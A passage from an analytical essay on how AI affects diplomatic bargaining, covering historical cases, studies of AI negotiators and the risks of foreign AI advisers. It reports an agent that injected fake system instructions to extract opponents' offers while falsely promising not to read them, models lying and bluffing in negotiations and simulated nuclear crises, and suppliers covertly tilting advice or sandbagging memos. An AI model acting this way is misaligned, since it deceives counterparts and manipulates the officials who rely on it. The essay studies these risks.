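The Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland, three disputes over fishing rights between 1958 and 1976, show how a weaker country can prevail when it has more at stake. Iceland extended its exclusive fishing zone from 12 nautical miles to 50 and finally to 200. Britain, with about 250 times as many people, sent warships to protect its trawlers. But fish provided most of Iceland's exports and only a small part of Britain's economy. Icelandic patrol boats could cut the trawlers' nets, and Britain was unwilling to sink an ally's ships over fishing rights. Iceland also threatened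 to close a base that NATO used to track Soviet submarines. In 1976 Britain gave way in return for six months of restricted fishing.

Linking fishing rights to submarine tracking was clever, but almost any Icelandic government would have thought of it. Iceland won mainly because it cared more and could hurt Britain in ways that Britain could not easily stop. The case is therefore good evidence that bargaining power depends on more than warships, but it does little to show that negotiating skill matters. It also suggests that a small country that cares enough about its health records or elections may refuse concessions to a much stronger country with an AI lead.

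### Talleyrand at the Congress of Vienna

Charles-Maurice de Talleyrand is the standard example of what a brilliant diplomat can achieve. He represented defeated France at the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15, where Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia had intended to settle the main questions among themselves. Talleyrand objected on behalf of the smaller states, and presented France as a country that wanted no territory and defended legitimate monarchs. By January 1815, France had a secret alliance with Austria and Britain and a place among the powers deciding Europe's future.

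The balance of power explains much of this success. Russia wanted most of Poland, and Prussia wanted all of Saxony. Austria and Britain opposed them, which left the victors split two against two. France was still one of the strongest countries in Europe, so either pair would have gained from its support. A less talented French minister might have received the same offer. Talleyrand contributed by making France an acceptable partner by the time the others needed one, and probably not every minister could have done that.

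Events later in 1815 are a rough test of how far Talleyrand's skill could go. Napoleon returned from exile in March and lost at Waterloo in June. The victors were now united, and their armies occupied France. Talleyrand was again in charge of French foreign policy, but he could not prevent them from demanding territory and a large indemnity, and he resigned in September. His ability had presumably not declined in eight months, so France's weaker position probably explains the worse result.

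### How much of the outcome to credit to skill

No study reliably measures how much of a bargaining outcome comes from skill, but the models allow a rough estimate. In the territorial dispute, the range that both sides prefer to war covers 25% of the territory. If competent negotiators get between 30% and 70% of that range for their side, replacing the worst of them with the best would gain that side 10% of the territory. Power and resolve would settle most of the rest. I expect skill to matter about this much in disputes over vital interests, and more in complicated trade negotiations, where negotiators can enlarge the surplus by finding good exchanges. Both judgements depend heavily on the assumed numbers.

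The separate contributions of skill and power are hard to measure, partly because their effects multiply. In the port example, raising A's share of the surplus from 50% to 90% adds $8 million, and reducing B's outside option by $20 million adds $10 million. Doing both adds $26 million. The extra $8 million comes from the combination, so any division of the credit is partly arbitrary.

The cases that historians can study are also a biased sample. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) points out that states often consider each other's capabilities before a crisis starts. A weak state that expects to lose may give way before anyone threatens it, so its concession never enters the data. The recorded crises are then the ones that power had not already settled, which makes power look less important than it is. Chance also affects which crises lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term*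 (Gartzke 1999) argues that explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

Skill is even harder to observe. Research on bargaining between EU governments, including Stefanie Bailer's 2004 study, commonly measures success by how close the final decision comes to what each government wanted. By that measure, a government that happened to want what most others wanted looks like an excellent negotiator. Diplomats also aren't assigned to countries at random. Strong states can afford good ones, so skill will tend to look more powerful than it is.

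Even a modest advantage could add up, because governments negotiate constantly. If A concluded 50 agreements like the one over the port, and better negotiators raised its share of the surplus from 50% to 60%, it would gain $2 million a year from each and $100 million a year in total, as much as the whole port earns. But most of A's partners would be no more willing than before to change their laws or alliances for A, and they would have good reason to get capable AI negotiators too.

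## How well AI systems negotiate

In 2022, researchers at Meta presented Cicero, the first AI system to play the board game Diplomacy as well as people do. In the game, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They make private deals between turns, then write down their moves at the same time, and the rules don't bind them to their promises. The researchers reported in *Science* that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

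It is hard to tell how much of this success came from talking, because Cicero coupled a language model with a planning module that proposed joint moves (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*). *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) notes that AI had already reached superhuman play in versions of Diplomacy without any communication.

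More recent tests mostly put general-purpose language models into short two-party negotiations. These tests measure bargaining skill more directly than Diplomacy does, but in much simpler situations.

### Against trained business students

The best comparison with people comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which MBA students at an elite American university negotiated with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In the first test, a student sold a property to GPT-5. Each side had a private price limit, and they had six rounds to agree on a price. Across 68 completed sales, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus.

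The students were always the sellers, so some of GPT-5's advantage could come from being the buyer. Zhu and colleagues did not have students negotiate this sale with each other, so the study doesn't show how people would divide the surplus.

In the second test, the students negotiated with GPT-5 over a job offer with seven issues to settle, just after a lesson on this kind of negotiation. They took 53.8% of the surplus, and GPT-5 took 46.2%. The comparison used only 40 negotiations, so the difference could be chance, and a modest real advantage for either side could have gone undetected.

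In a third test, also a negotiation over a job offer, both sides could gain by trading concessions. Pairs of students achieved 87% of the possible joint value, and two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1 did worse than the students, at about 80%, but reached about 90% when extra software made them track the other side's interests and plan each round. These results support the idea that, in a long agreement, AI could find good trades that officials would miss, though such trades give neither side power over the other.

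GPT-5 was therefore at least competitive with newly trained students in 2025, and probably better at haggling over a price. AI has met a much higher standard in persuasion, where it beat champion debaters. Newer models may well negotiate better.

### Which styles win

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues used a competition run from MIT to test how an AI negotiator should behave. They recruited 253 people to write instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with one another over a chair, a lease and a job. The first version covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in the journal PNAS covered more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the results are evidence about negotiating style but not about the value of a better model.

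Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached agreement more often but got less from each deal than colder agents did, while dominant agents got more. In the negotiations over several issues, warm agents still came out ahead overall because more of their negotiations ended in a deal. Suppose, for example, that a tough agent wins 60 points per deal but reaches a deal in only half its negotiations, while a warm one wins 45 points per deal and reaches a deal in 90% of them. The tough agent averages 30 points per negotiation and the warm one about 40.

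One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it won little. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible out of the deal, and it did well. These results are correlations, and people who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways.

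The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared before each of its nearly 400 negotiations by working through its aims, the importance of each issue and when it should walk away. Human negotiators know this method but rarely have time to apply it so consistently. Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", sent messages disguised as system instructions, asking its opponents to list their opening, middle and final offers. It falsely promised that it would not see the answers. This trick would be a serious risk for a government that let an AI negotiate unsupervised, though it would not work on a human diplomat.

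### How much a better model wins

Bergemann and colleagues compared five models released in 2025 in 15,000 negotiations over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself, and neither side knew the other's price limit. The table shows the average share of the surplus each model won when it reached a deal.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
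|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened by asking for three times its minimum price, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. It then came down faster than any of them, giving up about 55% of its remaining margin each round. This won it the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of completed deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer and did worst on both measures. Together with the MIT results, this suggests that an AI negotiator can demand a lot at first if it then makes concessions.

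The tournament also gives a rough idea of what an AI lead could be worth in bargaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept about 12% of the surplus when buying from o3, while another copy of o3 kept 32%. A government that could use only the weaker model would therefore lose about a fifth of the surplus. That loss would be large if repeated in every contract, but the government could avoid it by renting the better model or sending a competent official.

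Some weak models accepted deals that were worse than no deal, though they could have walked away. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time. A simple software check can prevent this by comparing each offer with the worst price the AI should accept before the AI agrees to it.

### When knowing more does not help

In bargaining theory, knowing the other side's limits or priorities is valuable. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could exploit such knowledge. Two copies of the open model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, colour, delivery and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of what the other wanted.

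Agents given the list of the other side's priorities usually described those priorities correctly in their written reasoning. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale from 0 for the worst acceptable deal to 1 for the ideal one. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but the buyer's gain probably is not. Sellers tended to use what they knew to please the buyer, without asking for much in return. The final price depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

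Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents, before every offer, to name something they would give and something they wanted in return. This did not make the agreements more efficient, and among informed agents it raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20%.

These were older models, and GPT-5's results in the job negotiations suggest that stronger models trade concessions better. The experiment is still a good reason not to assume that an AI can bargain with a government just because it can describe that government's priorities.

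A more capable model also does not reliably win more from its opponent. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a supplier over quantity and payment, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The three companies' strongest models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint profit, compared with 91.0% for their weakest. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

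How the two sides divided the profit depended more on which company had made the model. In negotiations between different companies' strongest models, Google's kept 48% of the profit as the seller and Alibaba's kept 27%. Within one company's range, the better model had a small advantage. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the profit and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. Liang and Xu also cite Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded real belongings for Anthropic's employees. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. The differences between companies may come from how each trains its models to behave, and a general lead in capability would not necessarily improve that behavior.

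The division depended most on how much each agent was told it would lose from delay. This factor accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain, which fits Rubinstein's theory that the more patient side gets more. Any government can tell an AI to be patient, with or without a capability lead. But in the experiment each agent knew how patient the other was, whereas a real opponent would suspect a bluff.

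### What direct training adds

A small model can overtake much larger ones if its developers train it to bargain. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters to buy products from an AI seller. After a completed deal, the model received the reward:

R = (B − P)/|B − C|

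Here B is the buyer's budget, P the agreed price and C the seller's cost. If the budget is $50, the cost is $30 and they agree on $35, the reward is 15/20, or 0.75. Walking away earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1.

During training, the model first learned to open with very low offers, and many talks ended in deadlock. It then raised its offers, and lowered them again after learning to keep the seller talking. For one product with a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and went up to $56 on its second turn. The trained model opened at $10 and bought the product for $30.

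On products it had not seen before, the trained model's average reward was 0.77. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.40, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which has over 30 times as many parameters as the trained model, averaged 0.34. The trained model had an advantage because it had been trained against the same kind of seller. When the seller was GPT-5.4 instead, the trained model still did better than GPT-5.4 did as the buyer, though it closed fewer deals.

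Even the trained model earned only 0.12 against a seller instructed to refuse almost every offer, while the other models earned about zero or less. The other party's resolve seems to limit what an AI can win much as it limits what human negotiators can win.

Training does not always work so well. When Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models on examples, the models' share of the surplus roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error brought the number of deals back up but reduced the models' share of the surplus somewhat.

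These results suggest that an AI lead may not give an actor a lasting advantage in bargaining, because a rival could catch up by training a modest model, without matching the leader's computing power. But models are unusually easy to train at haggling, because every negotiation ends within minutes with a score. Nobody can score a border treaty so quickly, and the leading company may be better at building realistic simulations for its models to practise in.

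### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, studied how AI models bargain in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

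At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times, twice because the simulation randomly replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. The models never chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when losing. Their most accommodating move was returning to their starting position, which made up about 7% of their choices.

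The models also deceived one another. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but when it chose more serious actions, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model, but it won 75% of games with a deadline, often by escalating suddenly near the end. A government that tested such a model only in exercises without a deadline could badly misjudge what it would recommend just before an ultimatum expired.

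After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time. Real governments have given way more often, fully complying with 41% of the military threats in Sechser's data. The models predicted one another well while behaviour stayed consistent, but they could be disastrously wrong when it changed. In one game, Claude was far ahead with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

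This is evidence that AI cannot yet read an opponent's resolve reliably enough to win concessions safely. An AI adviser that never recommends conceding could also lead its own government into a war that both sides wanted to avoid. But the models reasoned sensibly about credibility and bluffing without detailed instructions, so they could be useful for exploring what an adversary might do.

The simulation cannot show that AI would start a nuclear war, or that it is more aggressive than people would be in the same position. No humans played the game for comparison, although Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The states were fictional and every game had a winner, so the models may have treated conceding as losing. Some scenarios included a warning to a leader that the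 opportunity might not come again. Real leaders could die in a nuclear war, as could their families, and they have colleagues who can object.

Results also vary with the simulation's design. In the simulations described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, escalation often stayed limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes Payne's study as more careful than most of the headlines about it.

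### How these tests differ from diplomacy

All these negotiations had two sides, except Cicero's games. When there are more than two parties, the terms depend on which coalitions form. Cicero is evidence that AI can handle shifting alliances, but only in a game with fixed rules and goals.

The agreements in these tests were also final once both agents accepted them. A treaty may need approval from a legislature that took no part in the talks, so if an AI wins nearly all the surplus, the other country's legislature may reject the deal. The tests gave each side fixed goals, too, usually as points to add up. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that people often struggle to state their preferences this way, or refuse to trade some things, such as safety, for money. A cabinet that disagrees about what it wants cannot give its AI a clear goal.

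Reputation mattered little, because most of the negotiations were independent of one another. In the contests between AI models, Zhu and colleagues found lie rates of about 11% for Grok 4, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models that lied more than their opponents won slightly more. Trade officials who face the same counterparts for years would suffer for lies that were discovered, so results from single encounters probably overstate what a deceptive AI could gain.

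Talks that last for months would require different abilities than talks that end after six or ten rounds. An AI would have to keep track of changes of government, leaks and tentative promises. It could also prepare for every meeting as thoroughly as NegoMate did, which might help more in a long negotiation than clever haggling.

Companies already let AI handle routine negotiations on its own. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use it for deals with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart began in 2022 with renegotiations that its staff could not have handled one by one. A state with many small agreements to negotiate could benefit similarly.

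Foreign ministries have so far been more interested in getting advice from AI than in letting it negotiate, at least in crises. Payne writes that defence ministries, intelligence agencies and foreign-policy establishments are exploring how AI could support human judgement in crisis decisions. An official would still negotiate, while the AI estimated the other side's limits or drafted clauses. To measure how much an AI lead helps, researchers would have to compare diplomats who use the best model with equally good diplomats who use an older one. The experiments described here mostly let the AI negotiate alone, so they are weak evidence of how much it could achieve through an official who is free to ignore it.

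## Influence through governments' reliance on foreign AI advisers

Officials consult an AI adviser while they are still deciding, so its supplier can try to persuade them without first having to get a meeting, as a lobbyist must. If the supplier is foreign, it or its government could gain influence in four ways.

| Channel | What must be true | How the client could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tilting the advice | Officials act on the answer without checking it against an independent source | Ask the same question many times, changing only the names |
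| Deciding what the system will argue for | Nobody else in the ministry can make the missing argument well | Refusals are obvious, but half-hearted work is not |
| Seeing what officials ask | The supplier can read the questions and get them to its negotiators in time | Hardly at all |
| Threatening to cut access | Losing the system would cost the client more than conceding | An open threat is obvious, but officials may give way before anyone makes one |

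Governments already use foreign models for tasks that vary widely in importance. British civil servants have a set of tools, Humphrey, that sorts responses to public consultations and takes minutes. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that it ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion. In September 2025 Albania gave the title of minister for public procurement to Diella, a virtual assistant built with Microsoft on an OpenAI model.

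### Tilting the advice

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that comes closest to a government decision. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, they asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor and divide a city's remaining funds between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants discussed a first allocation with a chatbot and then settled on a final one. The researchers did not tell them that hidden instructions had made some of the chatbots liberal and others conservative.

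Democrats who talked to a conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and gave the money to veterans and public safety. Republicans who talked to a liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and veterans' services by 1.8, and gave more to education and welfare. The biased and neutral chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different subjects. The conservative one wrote about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. This kind of bias is hard to catch because each sentence can be reasonable on its own.

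About 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and the chatbot seemed to influence them as much as it influenced those who didn't. That comparison covered fewer than 200 people, though, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

AI can also influence people while it helps them write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, in which an assistant suggested ways to finish their sentences on subjects such as the death penalty. Slanted suggestions moved participants almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, or roughly 12 points on a 0–100 scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their views, and about three-quarters of those who had the assistant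 called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Neither study tested officials, and both measured effects immediately. A real mayor also has staff who would ask why the schools had lost funding. Knowing the subject may help only a little. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Kalla's finding that hidden persuasion barely moved chatbot users is less reassuring here because officials ask an adviser about the decision they have to make.

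### Leanings that models already have

A supplier may have some of this influence without intending to. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents from 0 to 100. Only the name of the foreign power supporting each policy changed. The table shows average scores, first when the model gave just a number and then when it also had to justify it.

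| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

Surprisingly, DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, rated Chinese and Russian policies lower when it had to explain its ratings, though it showed no reliable preference when it gave only a number. A ministry that checked an American model's written advice against a Chinese model's would have found that they agreed, and might have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

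Each model scored each combination only ten times, and both policies were technical. Part of the penalty may also be sensible, since a country has reason to care whether Russia will see reports of its cyber weaknesses. Chupilkin objects that the models apply this judgement unprompted and don't disclose how much it affects their scores. It could determine whether a government chooses a Chinese or a European customs system.

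Models have also differed in how readily they recommend force. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, used 400 crisis and diplomacy scenarios. When the only choice was whether to escalate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a small Llama model about 45%. The benchmark's paper, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. These models are now obsolete, and the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But newer models also behaved very differently from one another in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, so the choice of supplier probably still affects the advice.

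A client can look for such leanings by copying Chupilkin's method. This is easier with a model than with human advisers, who can't be asked the same question a thousand times. But the result depends on the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine leading models the official texts of Swiss referendums and found the models centrist, although they had looked progressive on a questionnaire's more abstract questions. Testing could also miss a supplier that tilted its model's answers only for one ministry, or only on a subject the auditors had not thought of.

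A government will not be able to detect a slight tilt from the record of past decisions either. Suppose an honest adviser would favour the supplier's country in half of all close decisions, and a tilted one would do so in 55%. The government would need about 400 such decisions to distinguish the tilt from chance.

### Deciding what the system will argue for

Suppliers, and the states that regulate them, also decide what a model will refuse to do. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot has declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. A Western company could similarly train its model to do poor work when a government asks for help with a tax on foreign technology companies or a plan to replace the company's product.

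If an AI adviser refused to draft a memo, the official would ask a colleague instead, but a weak memo is harder to notice than a refusal. If all the junior staff draft with the same AI system, the minister may receive a strong paper for one option and a weak paper for the other, and reasonably choose the better-argued option. A ministry can guard against this by keeping staff who could write a strong paper for the other option themselves.

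Large clients can set their own terms. In July 2025, a US executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A small country is less likely to get a supplier to change a model.

The career of Edwin Kemmerer, a Princeton economist, suggests that a foreign adviser with a fixed doctrine can shape the laws of several countries. He led missions to Colombia, Chile, Ecuador, Bolivia and Peru between 1923 and 1931, and recommended much the same thing everywhere: a central bank, the gold standard and tighter control of the budget. Governments usually enacted his laws with few changes. Paul Drake's history *The Money Doctor in the Andes* (1989) explains that Kemmerer's approval reassured American lenders, and that local politicians used the missions to pass reforms they already wanted.

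Foreign loans followed, and then the Depression. By the end of 1932 all five countries had left the gold standard and most had stopped paying their foreign debts, though the central banks survived. Kemmerer's advice gained influence quickly, but much of that influence came from the loans, and governments kept the policies only while it suited them. An AI adviser would probably also be most persuasive when following its advice helped a government get data centres or credit. Its most lasting influence might be on institutions, for example if it helped design a tax office around the AI supplier's software.

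### Seeing what officials ask

A trade ministry that asks an AI to help draft its fallback position reveals what it will accept. That knowledge is valuable in bargaining, and the AI's supplier could collect it without changing any answers, so the ministry would see nothing wrong.

The main precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so they could read the messages. American intelligence monitored Egypt's communications during the Camp David peace talks of 1978 and passed Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War.

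Many customers kept buying despite having grounds for suspicion. After the Falklands War, Argentina confronted the company, whose representative said that the Americans had probably broken an older speech-scrambling device but that the main machines were unbreakable. The Argentines believed him. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months. West Germany left the operation in the early 1990s, partly because it feared exposure, but the CIA stayed until 2018.

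The Crypto AG case is strong evidence that a supplier can read a client's secrets for decades. It is much weaker evidence of political control, since Iran and Libya were customers and remained hostile to the United States. The Soviet Union and China, the most important targets, distrusted the company and never bought its machines. Its customers thought they were dealing with a neutral Swiss firm, whereas every government knows that OpenAI is American and DeepSeek is Chinese.

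If a government downloads an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published, and runs it on its own computers, the developer cannot see the government's questions, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* explains. The government can therefore close this channel without having to detect its use, but any bias in the model would remain.

### Threatening to cut access

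Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks tend to depend on a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can use it to watch others or shut them out. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company through which banks send payment instructions. After the September 2001 attacks, American authorities obtained its data to trace terrorist finance. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

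Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, but sanctions on its oil had also hurt it badly, and nobody can say how much its exclusion from SWIFT contributed. Iran had no alternative to SWIFT because almost every foreign bank it might deal with used the same network. An AI model is easier to replace, since a ministry can use one that other countries don't.

The first large test with AI came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, launched days earlier. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. A researcher at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, according to Tech Policy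 Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that none of them were abroad. A foreign ministry that had lost Fable 5 therefore could not replace it with OpenAI's new model. The department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos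 and Fable models*. Access returned the next day.

The order was a security measure and made no demands of foreign governments, so it cannot show whether they would have made concessions to get the models back. They also lost little, because the models were only days old and the order did not affect Anthropic's earlier ones. But the order showed that Washington could cut off its allies within hours, and that a second American supplier was not a reliable backup.

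Cutting off everyone also hurt the United States, whose own companies lost the models. A government trying to coerce one ministry would want to block only that ministry's accounts, which should be far easier than checking every user's nationality. Its legal power to do so is less certain. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely was not an export, and one of Anthropic's customers has challenged the order in court. Even so, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was still dictating which companies could use new models.

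### National models, open weights and contracts

The European Commission protested that security measures "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called for faster action to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that India's government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure.

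The worry behind these announcements predated them. In February, the think tank CNAS (2026) had described many countries as hedging against the possibility that Washington would restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. According to consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland already had national language models built wholly or partly on those of the French company Mistral. Building on someone else's published model is much cheaper than starting from nothing, but the builder still needs a newer model to build on every year or so.

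Open-weight models offer the quickest way out of this reliance, because nobody can take back files that a government has already downloaded. Hürriyet Daily News describes growing interest in these models, especially Chinese ones, after the June order. Its main figure is the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, which fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The order was issued in mid-June, so it can explain little of that fall, and lower prices probably explain more.

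CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Access to new models could also end. CNAS noted in July that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, perhaps by not publishing them. Governments would keep the versions they had, but those would fall further behind every month.

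Contracts protect a client from its supplier much more than from the supplier's government. A ministry can insist on advance notice of changes, a fixed version of the model and domestic storage of its data. But Anthropic could not have kept a promise of uninterrupted service on 12 June without breaking American law. The freedom to change supplier may be more useful than such guarantees. The Guardian reported in 2025 that Britain paid for models by usage through its existing cloud contracts, which let it switch when a better supplier appeared.

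### Handing over the decision

All four channels matter more if officials stop making the final decision. AI companies publicly debated handing decisions to AI in November 2026. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases thought it should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, head of AI at Meta, argued for keeping people in charge. Newsweek reported that Dario Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern a society and letting it complete a task such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

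This distinction is harder to apply to a government than to a car. An AI that decides one benefit claim is completing a task. If it decides every claim, the way it treats doubtful cases becomes the country's benefits policy, which a foreign supplier may have set. Elected politicians could still change the rules, but only if someone noticed the pattern. Voters may not insist on a human adviser. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Europeans considered budget decisions equally legitimate whether or not AI had assisted the politicians who made them.

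Suppliers also compete, so each has a commercial reason to present itself as the one that keeps its clients in control. The dispute is therefore poor evidence of how any of them would treat a foreign government that depended on it.

### What the ability to switch is worth

As in other bargaining, a supplier can extract less by threatening a client that has better alternatives. Suppose a foreign AI system saves a government $4 million a month, and the supplier threatens to withdraw it for a year.

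| Alternative | Most the government should concede to avoid the cut ($ million) |
|---|---|
| None | 48.0 |
| One that is 80% as useful, after three months without any system | 19.2 |
| One that is 80% as useful and already installed | 9.6 |
| One that is 40% as useful and already installed | 28.8 |

Having a good replacement ready removes four-fifths of the supplier's leverage. A capability lead restores some of it by making the replacement less useful in comparison. Even so, a national government would not change its foreign policy to save $48 million. The threat becomes serious only when dependence has built up over years, to the point where losing the system would stop something essential, such as pension payments, and officials no longer know how to do the work without it.

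Carrying out a threat against one ministry would also hurt the supplier, which would lose that client and alarm the others, many of which could still leave. The supplier's leverage is greatest if it never uses it, so it has reason to prefer vague hints to explicit demands. A supplier that wants influence and expects clients to stay may do better by keeping its prices low and its service excellent.

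Switching suppliers protects a client less well against the other channels of influence. The new supplier's advice may also be slanted, possibly in the same direction, since models can share leanings. The choice of model still matters, though. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given their users much more neutral answers than any of five other models would have. But switching cannot erase the old supplier's knowledge of what officials asked, or reverse a treaty they signed on its advice.

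## Detection, attribution and backlash

A slanted AI adviser or a network of fake accounts can change a decision, but the target may find out and reverse it. For that to happen, someone must notice the operation and identify who is behind it, and the target must then react.

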